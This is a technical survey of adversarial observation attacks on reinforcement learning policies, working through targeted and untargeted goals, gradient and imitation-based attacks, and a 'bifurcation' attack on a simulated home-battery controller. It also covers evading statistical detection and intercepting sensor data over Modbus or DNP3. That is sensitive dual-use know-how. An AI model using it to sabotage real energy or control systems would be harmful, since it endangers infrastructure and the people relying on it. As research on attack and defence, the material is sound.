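# Targeted and untargeted adversarial examples against non-differentiable decision policies

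## Policies, perturbed observations and what a gradient gives an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a system decide wrongly. The best-known cases come from image recognition. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. Systems that choose actions, such as game players, robots and industrial controllers, have the same weakness. An attack on such a system is targeted if the attacker wants one particular action, and untargeted if any action other than the one the system would have taken will do. Most methods for finding the alteration use a derivative, but many decision systems do not have a useful one.

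### A controller and its return

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns an observation into an action. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) trained an agent to charge and discharge a house's battery in CityLearn, a simulator of buildings connected to an electricity grid. The agent's observation at each time step consists of 31 numbers, including the outdoor temperature, humidity and sunlight (with forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead), the price of electricity, the household's load, the output of its solar panels and the charge left in the battery. The policy maps these numbers to one of 20 actions, each a level of charging or discharging. *MERLIN* (2023), which also uses CityLearn, describes the action as the amount of energy to store or release at that step.

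After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task, here using less energy. The return is the total reward over an episode, in this case a simulated year. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return, often counting later rewards for less. After 500 training episodes, the building used 88% as much electricity with this controller as without one.

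A policy need not be a neural network. A rule such as "charge whenever the price is below a threshold" is also a policy. *CityLearn v2* (2024) presents the simulator as a test bed for rule-based controllers, controllers that plan with a model, and learned controllers.

### What the attacker may change

Write $x$ for the observation and $\pi(x)$ for the action that the policy chooses. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and the victim, meaning the policy under attack, acts on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. An adversarial example for the policy is an altered observation that stays within a size limit and changes the action in a way that meets the attacker's goal; at the least, $\pi(x+\delta)\neq\pi(x)$. The limit is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and the commonest measure of size is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single feature:

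$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

Under this measure, an attacker can change all 31 readings at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. An L1 bound instead limits the sum of the absolute changes across all readings, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few of them.

A single $\varepsilon$ makes sense only if the features share a scale. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that a uniform budget changed solar generation and net consumption by many times the size of the readings, because the simulator scales these two features differently from the rest. For an attack meant to escape notice, they allowed changes of 0.03 to most features, 0.00048 to net consumption, and none to solar generation or the time features. They also kept every reading between 0 and 1, because a negative value for sunlight would reveal the attack. This range constraint alone reduced the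 attack's effect by more than a third. A budget therefore reflects an assumption about which readings would look plausible. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines it in this general way, as a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$.

In the same paper's threat model, the attacker alters what the victim observes but changes neither the victim nor the world. The agent picks its action from the false observation, and the environment then moves on from the true state. For example, altered readings can lead the controller to charge the battery when it is already nearly full. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control of the data a deployed model receives as a separate capability from control of the model itself. Control of the data can be much easier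 to get. Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that Modbus and DNP3, two communication protocols common in energy systems, allow someone on the local network to intercept sensor data and change it in transit.

A false observation does harm only by changing the agent's decision. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, where they distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on the environment's dynamics. If the policy picks the same action despite the false observation, the episode continues unchanged. But an attacker who alters only observations can still eliminate the agent's entire return. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which an attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, and the policy that was optimal without the attacker earns nothing. A policy that acts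 at random keeps its modest return because it ignores its observations.

### Following the gradient

How does an attacker find $\delta$? Suppose first that the quantity to be raised is a linear function of the observation, $g(x)=w^\top x$. The perturbation changes it by

$$w^\top\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i ,$$

and since each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, every term is largest when $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The total gain is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. It grows with the number of features, which is why changes that look negligible one at a time can matter together. If every weight had size 1, a budget of 0.05 on 31 readings would move $g$ by 1.55. A budget of 0.001 on the 28,224 pixel values that a typical Atari-playing network takes in would move it by 28.

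A linear function often approximates a neural policy well enough near $x$. Let $\pi(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$, and define the loss $J(x,a)=-\log\pi(a\mid x)$, which is large when the policy assigns $a$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature of the observation, takes the place of $w$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step along the sign of this gradient.

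Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a step followed by a projection $\Pi$ back into the allowed set. To push the victim away from its original action $a_0$, the attacker climbs the loss for that action:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(x^t,a_0)\big).$$

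To pull it towards a chosen action $a^*$, the attacker descends the loss for the chosen one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(x^t,a^*)\big).$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives both signs for image classifiers. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by the same three researchers, explains that the minus sign is there because raising the target's log-probability is the same as lowering its loss. The first formula has no target action. It moves the observation in the direction that reduces the probability of $a_0$ fastest, and the result is whichever action then becomes most probable.

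With the L∞ norm, the projection is clipping. Suppose the price reading is 0.40, the budget is 0.05, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the sign stays positive. Five steps take the reading to 0.45. The sixth would take it to 0.46, but the projection returns it to 0.45. Broda-Milian and colleagues used this budget and initial step size against their battery controllers, running 100 iterations and halving the step size every 25.

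Kurakin and colleagues report that, on an ImageNet classifier whose gradients they could compute, one-step FGSM caused errors on 63–69% of images, while repeated steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability caused errors on more than 99%. Both figures count any misclassification, whether or not the image was classified as the target. It is less clear whether PGD finds the best perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only first derivatives will do much better. Their experiments don't rule out an isolated, better point, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use something other than derivatives.

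### What the attacker can see

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker can compute $\nabla_x J$, which requires the victim's parameters. Attackers often have less information. The four levels below differ in what the attacker learns about the victim, but at every level the attacker can alter the observation.

| Level of access | What the attacker sees | What this gives in the way of a gradient |
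|---|---|---|
| Full access | The policy's structure and parameters | The exact gradient, if the policy has one |
| Scores only | A score or probability for every action, on observations the attacker submits | An estimate, from small differences between scores |
| Chosen action only (hard-label access) | The action alone, on observations the attacker submits | No slope, only whether the action changed |
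| Past records only | Logged observations, usually with the actions taken | The gradient of a model trained on the log |

A query is an observation submitted to the victim, together with the answer, and attacks at the two middle levels of access depend on queries. The simplest way to estimate a gradient from scores is to nudge each feature up and down in turn. Estimating one gradient this way takes 62 queries for the battery controller and 56,448 for an Atari frame. Schott and colleagues list more sophisticated methods that need hundreds or thousands of queries for each observation they attack. A controller in service answers only one observation per time step, so an attacker who needs that many queries must have a copy of the controller to query freely. Nudging fails with hard-label access because almost any small nudge returns the same action, so the measured difference is zero.

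An attacker with records of the victim's past behaviour can mount an attack without querying it. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who can eavesdrop on a victim playing an Atari game and change the frames it sees, but cannot play the game themselves. When the attacker could log the victim's actions, it could train a network to imitate them. Attacks using that network's gradients hurt the victim about as much as attacks using the gradients of a second agent trained in the same game. When the log held only frames, the attacker could still train a network to predict the next frame and use its gradients, generally with weaker results. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that the imitation approach also worked against the battery controllers, raising electricity use, though it needed larger distortions than an attack using the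 victim's own parameters.

"White-box" means full access, but "black-box" covers several kinds of access. NIST uses it both for attackers who receive scores and for those who receive only the final decision. Other authors extend it to attackers who never query the victim but can train their own agents in its environment. Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information each one uses, which is safer when comparing results.

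### The first attacks on trained game players

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended the gradient attack from image classifiers to policies. It attacked neural networks that played four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) from the last four screen images. The networks were trained with DQN, which learns a value for each action and takes the highest-valued one, or with TRPO or A3C, which learn action probabilities directly. Because a policy has no correct label, the attack treated the action the policy ranked highest as the correct one and used FGSM to push the policy away from it. The paper measured success by the fall in return, averaged over ten episodes, rather than by the share of actions changed.

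An attacker with full access to the policy could, in many cases, cut the return by half or more with an L∞ budget of only 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1. All three kinds of policy were vulnerable, DQN policies most of all. For the same $\varepsilon$, perturbations with an L1 budget did the most damage by changing a few pixels a lot. In Pong, the best such perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

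Huang and colleagues then computed the perturbation from the gradient of a different policy trained for the same game and applied it to the victim. This worked when the two policies shared a training algorithm and differed only in their random starting point. When the algorithms also differed, it still lowered the return significantly in most games. The drop was smaller when the attacker knew less. Neither variant required queries, but in both the attacker had to be able to train a policy in the same game, which Inkawhich and colleagues consider rather unrealistic.

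Two caveats apply to the headline figure. A change of 0.001 is less than half a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding to 8 bits would erase it. An attacker would have to add it after the image had been converted to higher-precision numbers. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small random noise badly hurts Atari agents that weren't trained with noise, so some of the early damage may reflect a general sensitivity to noise. However, their attacks still worked on agents trained with noise.

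A DQN policy puts all its probability on the highest-valued action, and a small change to the screen usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient of the loss is zero for almost every input. In 2017, Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the action values into smooth probabilities, but only to compute the attack; the victim still chose actions as before. They could do this because they had access to the network and knew that it had a differentiable layer just before the choice of action. A decision tree or a planner that searches ahead may have no such layer, and an attacker who sees only actions could not use one anyway. Brendel and colleagues list non-differentiable parts among the simple defences against gradient attacks. Such parts hide which way to change the observation, but an altered observation that fools the policy may still exist. This leaves open what an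 attacker can use in place of the derivative, and whether the answer changes when the attack must produce one particular action.

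## When an attack counts as targeted or untargeted

A targeted attacker has a narrower aim than an untargeted one, and how much narrower depends on the policy's decision regions. The decision region $R_a$ is the set of observations for which the policy chooses action $a$. Since the policy chooses exactly one action for each observation, the regions cover the observation space without overlapping. The battery controller, for example, divides its observation space into at most 20 regions.

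### Both goals as sets of observations

Let $a_0=\pi(x)$ be the action that the victim takes on the true observation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered observation lands anywhere in

$$U=\{z:\pi(z)\neq a_0\}.$$

A targeted attack on a named action $t\neq a_0$ succeeds only in

$$R_t=\{z:\pi(z)=t\}.$$

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) define the two goals this way for image classifiers. The budget $\varepsilon$ is a separate condition. Neither definition involves a gradient or a score, so both apply equally to a neural network, a decision tree or a list of rules.

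Work on image classifiers often compares the outcome with the correct label instead of the original prediction. The label and the prediction differ when the classifier is already wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack that accepts any incorrect label needs no perturbation in the other 20% of cases. For a policy, the comparison is with $a_0$, so an unaltered observation never counts as a success.

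Many policies output probabilities, and for these Schott and colleagues state the goals in terms of a divergence $D$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The untargeted attacker maximises the divergence from the original distribution,

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big),$$

and the targeted attacker minimises the divergence from a chosen distribution $T$,

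$$\min_\delta\; D\big(T,\,\pi(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. If $T$ puts all its probability on $t$, this reduces to $-\log\pi(t\mid x+\delta)$, which is the loss that targeted PGD minimizes.

The untargeted version matches the set $U$ less neatly, because a divergence score means little unless one knows how the victim turns probabilities into an action. With two actions, a perturbation that moves their probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of about 0.23 but leaves the most probable action unchanged. A move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) has a divergence of only 0.0008 but changes the most probable action. If the victim always takes its most probable action, only the smaller move succeeds. If the victim samples its action from these probabilities, the larger move matters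 far more, because the victim now takes the second action four times as often.

### The nearest target sets the untargeted distance

Define the smallest perturbation that achieves each goal:

$$d_U=\inf\{\|\delta\|:\pi(x+\delta)\neq a_0\},\qquad d_t=\inf\{\|\delta\|:\pi(x+\delta)=t\}.$$

The infimum (greatest lower bound) replaces the minimum because a region may not include its own edge. If no permitted observation produces $t$, then $d_t=\infty$. For a policy with finitely many actions,

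$$d_U=\min_{t\neq a_0} d_t .$$

Any perturbation that produces some $t\neq a_0$ also changes the action, so $d_U\le d_t$ for every $t$, and therefore $d_U\le\min_t d_t$. Conversely, any perturbation that changes the action produces some $t\neq a_0$, so its size is at least $d_t\ge\min_t d_t$. Therefore $d_U\ge\min_t d_t$. The argument works for any policy and any measure of size, provided the measure is the same for all targets.

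In a footnote, Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to attack every target and keep the closest result. Their experiments used only targeted attacks, and they reported results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a target picked at random.

A defender can also use the identity to work out what a guarantee covers. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) calls a class reachable if some perturbation within the budget produces it. An untargeted attack is possible exactly when at least one other action is reachable, so a proof that no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ changes the action also rules out every targeted attack at that budget. With more than two actions, ruling out a single target does not rule out an untargeted attack. For example, proving that an attacker cannot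 force a car to brake does not show that the attacker cannot make it swerve. A defender of the battery controller who worked target by target would have to rule out all 19 alternatives. With only two actions, there is one alternative, so $U$ and $R_t$ are the same set and the two goals coincide.

All of this concerns true smallest distances, which attacks rarely find. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the distance an attack returns is an upper bound on the true one. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets to save time, so the easiest target in their sample may not have been the easiest overall. If an attack fails on every target, the victim may still be vulnerable to a better search.

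### A policy with three actions

Consider a policy that takes in two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and picks the action with the highest score:

$$A=1,\qquad B=0.6+2x_1,\qquad C=0.2+x_2 .$$

At the observation (0, 0) the scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the policy chooses A. It switches to B once $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, and to C only once $x_2$ exceeds 0.8. The L∞ distances are therefore $d_B=0.2$, $d_C=0.8$ and $d_U=0.2$.

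With a budget of 0.5, an untargeted attack can succeed by moving the observation to (0.3, 0), which raises B's score to 1.2. The same budget cannot force C, whose score can reach only 0.7 while A's stays at 1. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker cannot change the decision, and with 0.9, the attacker can force either B or C.

At 0.9 the two goals lead to different perturbations, because a targeted attacker has to make the target action outscore every other action, not only the original one. Suppose the attacker converts the scores into smooth probabilities and takes one FGSM step. Raising either reading makes A less probable, so the untargeted step moves the observation to (0.9, 0.9). B then scores 2.4 and C scores 1.1, so the policy chooses B. A step towards C raises $x_2$ but lowers $x_1$, which reduces B's score. At (−0.9, 0.9), B scores −1.2 and C scores 1.1, so the policy chooses C.

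*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves the rule behind these distances for linear scores and the L2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance). The nearest alternative is the one with the smallest score gap divided by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. The gap is how far the score has to rise, and the gradient is how fast it rises. B has a gap of 0.4 and a rate of 2, so its result is 0.2; C has a gap of 0.8 and a rate of 1, so its result is 0.8. (The L2 and L∞ distances agree here because each alternative depends on only one reading.) The runner-up is not always the easiest action to force. If C's score were $0.2+10x_2$ instead, its result would be 0.08, making C the nearest alternative even though its score at (0, 0) was still the lowest.

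### Cases at the edge of the definitions

Authors use "targeted" and "untargeted" loosely, so an attack's condition for success is a better guide than its label. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, describes a search for the smallest perturbation towards "a given target action", but the stated constraint is only that the victim's best action should change. By the definitions above, that attack is untargeted. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "untargeted" means that the attacker tries to minimise the victim's cumulative reward. Schott and colleagues use "untargeted" both for this and for changing the victim's action. They also call an attack targeted if it maximises a reward the attacker has designed, such as one for crashing a vehicle. Reward-based criteria apply to a whole episode, and an attack can meet them without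 specifying a particular action.

**Several equally good actions.** Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. A perturbation that switches it from left to right counts as a successful untargeted attack but does no harm. Korkmaz uses a measure that would reveal this. It takes the value the victim assigns to its original action in the true state and subtracts the value it assigns there to the action it takes on the altered input. If the difference is zero, the two actions are equally good by the victim's own estimate. An attacker who wants to do damage can exclude actions whose value is close to the best from counting as successes, and the remaining actions then form a target group.

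**A target group.** *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, extends the targeted goal to a set $G$ of labels that excludes the original one; the attack succeeds if the output is anywhere in $G$. The proof above carries over and gives

$$d_G=\min_{t\in G} d_t .$$

The attack is targeted if $G$ holds one action and untargeted if it holds every action except $a_0$. Any other group lies between the two, as when an attacker wants a driving policy to brake hard but accepts any of several hard-braking levels. Adding actions to $G$ can shorten the distance or leave it unchanged.

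**Continuous actions.** A robot's action is often a list of real numbers, such as the torque at each joint. Unless the policy is constant near $x$, arbitrarily small perturbations change the action, so $d_U=0$. The untargeted definition then counts a torque change of 0.0001 as a success, which makes it useless. One remedy, which Schott and colleagues give in general form, is to look for the smallest perturbation that moves the policy's output by at least a set threshold. Another, used in Zhang and colleagues' Maximal Action Difference attack, is to fix the perturbation budget and make the change in the action as large as possible. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this attack as a baseline and notes that it can disturb a victim strongly without aiming to make the victim less safe. Both remedies are untargeted because the attacker specifies how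 far the action should move but not where.

A targeted attack on a continuous action needs some tolerance, since requiring a torque of exactly 0.4 would count almost every near miss as a failure. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated robots that act on camera images, and counted a success whenever one chosen component of the action fell inside a set interval. For a running robot, this was the fourth of six components, and the interval was 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Such an attack is targeted for that component and leaves the other five free. A wider interval is easier to hit, and one that contains the victim's usual action can produce successes without any attack. The success rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the unattacked victim acts inside the interval.

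**"Do nothing" as the target.** *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) uses a version of Pong in which the victim can move its paddle up, move it down or stand still. Standing still is one of the victim's actions, so forcing it is a targeted attack. A robot with continuous torques may have no separate idle action. The attacker would then have to define one, for example as every torque within a small interval around zero, or around whatever values hold the robot in place. Stopping the victim from finishing its task is a different goal. Many sequences of actions would achieve it, and success is measured by the failure rate.

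An attack can be targeted even if its target changes at every step. Behzadan and Munir considered an attacker who trains a policy on the attacker's own reward, then perturbs each observation so that the victim prefers that policy's action. Their victim was still learning, and the attacker computed the perturbations on a replica of its network. The natural measure of this attack is the action-match rate. By contrast, an attacker who finds the nearest region and then names it as the target is effectively running an untargeted attack, because by the minimum identity it succeeds exactly when an untargeted attack would. An attack that picks the most harmful reachable action falls between these two cases, because it succeeds if any harmful action is reachable, but the choice among them still matters.

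Researchers testing image classifiers often aim an attack at one class but count any misclassification as a success. *Adversarial Frontiers* treats the target in such tests only as a guide for the search. By the same reasoning, the success rate of over 99% that Kurakin and colleagues reported is untargeted, even though their search had a target.

### Whether targeted attacks are harder

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, and Yuan and colleagues call reaching a specified class "substantially more restrictive" than causing any error. The identity $d_U=\min_t d_t$ supports the weaker claim that the distance $d_t$ to any target $t$ is at least the distance $d_U$ to the nearest other region. The two distances are equal for at least one target, and an attacker who wants that action needs no larger a perturbation than an untargeted attack does.

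Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones only if the attacker fixes the target in advance or draws it at random, regardless of which region is nearest. In the three-action example, an untargeted attack needs a perturbation of 0.2. A targeted attack needs 0.2 to reach B and 0.8 to reach C, so a random target needs 0.5 on average. Over an episode, a fixed target may be the nearest action at one step and out of reach at the next.

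Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks on image classifiers they had full access to. They trained networks to recognise vegetable seeds, dishes of food and the generators of AI-made images, at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and attacked the most robust network at each resolution. To succeed on 90% of images, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones, averaged over targets, and 3.0 to 6.5 times for the hardest target. Because this measure squares the changes, the perturbations themselves were about 1.5 to 2 times as large on average, and 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest target. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but kept it fixed for the targeted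 ones.

They also prove that the relative gap approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof assumes that every class keeps at least a fixed share of the input space and that the images of a class aren't concentrated in a tiny part of it. The paper's measurements show that real images are concentrated this way, so the theorem cannot explain the experimental results. Those results are also mixed. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, the average ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for image generators. The researchers attribute the exceptions to numerical noise in very small perturbations.

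These ratios may not hold for policies. A controller with 31 readings is far from the high-dimensional limit, and some actions may occupy much less of the observation space than others. A policy may choose an action only in rare emergencies, or never, as when no leaf of a decision tree leads to it. If the policy never chooses the target action, $d_t$ is infinite and a targeted attack fails at any perturbation budget.

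Difficulty depends not only on distance but also on how hard the perturbation is to find, and naming a target can make the search easier. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing image classifiers, combines untargeted searches with targeted searches on the nine highest-scoring alternatives. Melamed and colleagues show ImageNet pictures on which all of these failed, although a targeted attack on the class ranked 18th or 52nd succeeded. Each of those successes is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted searches had missed perturbations that existed. With full access, the attacker could use the ratio of score gap to gradient to decide which classes to try. With hard-label access, that ratio is unavailable, and a targeted attacker may need many queries to find any altered observation that produces the target, whereas an untargeted attacker can start from the first one that produces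 a different action.

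## Why changing the action may not lower the reward

Both goals, as defined so far, concern a single decision. Most attackers of a controller care about what happens over an episode, which a successful attack on one decision may not change much. The new action may be no worse than the original, and even many slightly worse actions may not reduce the victim's return much.

A short formula connects the three outcomes. Suppose the victim is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action on the same observation. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in the true state $s$ and then carries on without interference. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return it can expect from $s$ with no interference at all. A forced action is worse than the original if $V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)$ is positive, and the total loss is

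$$V^\pi(s_0)-V^{\text{attacked}}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V^\pi(s_t)-Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states and actions of the attacked episode and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The formula holds because $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected reward at step $t$ plus $\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. The values of the intermediate states therefore cancel, leaving only the starting value and the rewards.

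Counting changed actions shows how many terms of this sum could differ from zero, but not how large they are. Some terms may be negative, because a victim that acts badly can gain reward when an attacker changes its usual action. For example, in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated hopping robot to resist attacks, which somewhat reduced its ordinary performance. Its average return was 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under an attack guided by estimates of how good each action was.

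Zhang and colleagues prove that the lost return is at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can make to the victim's action probabilities. The constant is so large that, with $\gamma=0.99$, the bound becomes weaker than the trivial limit on lost return once the probabilities can shift by about 1%. For a deterministic victim, any change of action shifts them by 100%, so the bound is useful only if the attacker cannot change any action.

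### A controller with almost every action changed

Broda-Milian and colleagues compared changes in their battery controllers' actions with the resulting loss of performance. They mainly attacked the 20-action controller, which they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They divide each performance metric by its value for the same building without a learned controller, so lower is better and 1 means no benefit. One metric, ramping, measures how sharply demand jumps from hour to hour.

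| Attack on the 20-action controller | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted, searching within a budget | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, seeking the smallest perturbation | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Targeted at the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the victim's actions, yet the building still used 7–9% less electricity than it would have with no controller. According to the researchers, a small change to the readings often moves the victim only to a neighbouring action, such as charging slightly faster. Such a change counts as a successful untargeted attack but wastes little power.

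To find the worst action, the attack used a second PPO policy, trained in the same simulator with the sign of the reward reversed so that it learned to waste electricity. At each step, the target was the action this policy selected. Electricity consumption rose to 3.7 times its unattacked level.

However, the two attacks did not have the same limit on perturbation size. The targeted attack looked for the smallest perturbation that reached its target, however large, and its perturbations were about ten times the size of the untargeted ones. They shifted temperature readings by several degrees at every step, which an operator could easily notice. The figure of 3.27 therefore measures the damage done by the worst actions rather than what an attacker could do unnoticed.

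### Targeting the opposite decision

Broda-Milian and colleagues then looked for an attack between these two. If the controller would have charged, the attacker accepts any level of discharging, and vice versa, so the group of target actions depends on the controller's original action.

Let $z_i$ be the network's score for action $i$, and $y$ the original action. A standard untargeted attack lowers the difference

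$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i ,$$

which turns negative once some other action outscores the original. The grouped version compares the original only with the actions in the group $G$:

$$z_y-\max_{i\in G}z_i .$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for charging fast, 1.9 for charging slowly, 1.2 for discharging slowly and 0.5 for discharging fast. The first difference, between the two highest scores, is 0.1, and the easiest way to make it negative is to switch the victim to slow charging. The grouped difference, between the highest charging score and the highest discharging score, is 0.8, and lowering it means raising the score of a discharging action relative to the charging scores.

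Most attack software has no option for groups, so the researchers put the grouping into the attacker's copy of the network. They added a final "bifurcation" layer that works as follows:

1. It takes the highest score among the charging actions.
2. It takes the highest score among the discharging actions.
3. It passes only these two numbers to the attack software.

The software then runs an ordinary untargeted attack on a two-class classifier, so any success reverses the decision. The layer also covers a case that the grouped difference misses. In the example, a perturbation might raise slow discharging above fast charging but leave slow charging ranked highest. The grouped difference would be negative although the victim still charges. The two-number version counts a success only when a discharging action ranks above every charging action.

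A controller with continuous actions outputs one number $y$, positive for charging and negative for discharging. For this controller, the layer returns the pair $(y,-y)$. When the controller is charging, the first number is larger, and an attack must push $y$ below zero to make the second one larger. A direct attack is designed only to move the output far from its original value, which it can do by making a charging controller charge faster.

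The researchers compared direct and bifurcated attacks using PGD with $\varepsilon=0.05$. The continuous victim was a controller trained with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. Without an attack, it performed almost as well as the 20-action controller.

| Victim and attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (SAC), direct | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
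| Continuous (SAC), bifurcated | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| 20 actions (PPO), direct | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| 20 actions (PPO), bifurcated | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

The bifurcated attack made the continuous controller worse than no controller. The 20-action controller still saved some electricity because the attack did not reverse its decision on about three-quarters of the steps. The share of reversed decisions is an imperfect guide to harm, because the timing and size of the reversals also matter. The direct attack on the continuous controller and the bifurcated attack on the 20-action controller reversed about the same share of decisions, but consumption was 1.02 under the direct attack and 0.96 under the bifurcated one.

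### Detection and defence

The attack designed to escape notice, with a separate limit for each reading, raised the continuous SAC controller's consumption by 0.085, about 50% more than a direct attack did under the same limits. To check whether it was inconspicuous, Broda-Milian and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. For a baseline, they randomly split the 24 hours of each day into two halves 100 times and compared the halves. The altered readings differed from the true ones by less than the two halves differed from each other in any of these splits.

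The attack was easier to detect in the changes from one hour to the next. About 98% of these changes stayed within the normal range, but the test clearly distinguished their overall distribution from the original. The altered readings jumped too much from hour to hour, even though each was plausible alone. The test compared them with the true readings, which a real operator would not have. It also used a whole year of data at once, so a brief attack would be harder to catch.

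When the bifurcation layer was also added to the attack that imitates the controller from its logs, a single gradient step on the imitation cancelled the electricity savings at $\varepsilon\approx0.05$ for a continuous PPO controller, 0.06 for SAC and 0.13 for the 20-action controller. Random noise did no significant damage even at 0.2. But budgets above 0.03 were statistically detectable, so this attacker could not cancel the savings without being detectable.

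Coarser actions were the least demanding defence. Under the inconspicuous attack, consumption rose by only 0.025 for the 20-action PPO controller, compared with 0.104 for a PPO controller with continuous actions. The comparison is imperfect because the continuous version needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward. It is unclear why coarser actions help. Untargeted attacks changed nearly all of the 20-action controller's decisions, so coarseness did not simply prevent small perturbations from changing the action.

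The second defence was adversarial training by the method of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains the victim and an attacker in turn. It nearly eliminated the effect of the kind of attacker used in training and reduced the damage from gradient attacks. However, the hardened controller used more electricity than the ordinary one, both when nobody was attacking it and under untargeted attacks. Hardening was more worthwhile against the imitation attack, where it cut the extra damage from bifurcation by more than half. The researchers do not generally recommend it for a home battery, but suggest it could make sense for a large storage plant.

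All of these figures come from one battery in one simulated building, and every victim was a neural network. Nearly all the attacks used gradients from the victim or from an imitation of it. The finding that most changed actions do little harm should carry over to any controller with graded actions, including one built from rules, but the budgets and percentages may not.

### Lowering the return is a targeted problem

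The bifurcated attack relied on the attacker knowing that reversing a battery's decision lowers the reward. In other tasks, the attacker may have to work out which action does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues give an equation for the lowest return that an attacker can force on a fixed policy. At each state, it minimizes the sum of immediate and later rewards over all permitted observations. They prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to this lowest return.

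For a deterministic victim, the equation becomes simpler. If two false observations produce the same action, they lead to the same reward and the same chances for the next state, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one over the other. Let $A_\varepsilon(s)$ be the set of actions reachable within the budget. The lowest return $W$ then satisfies

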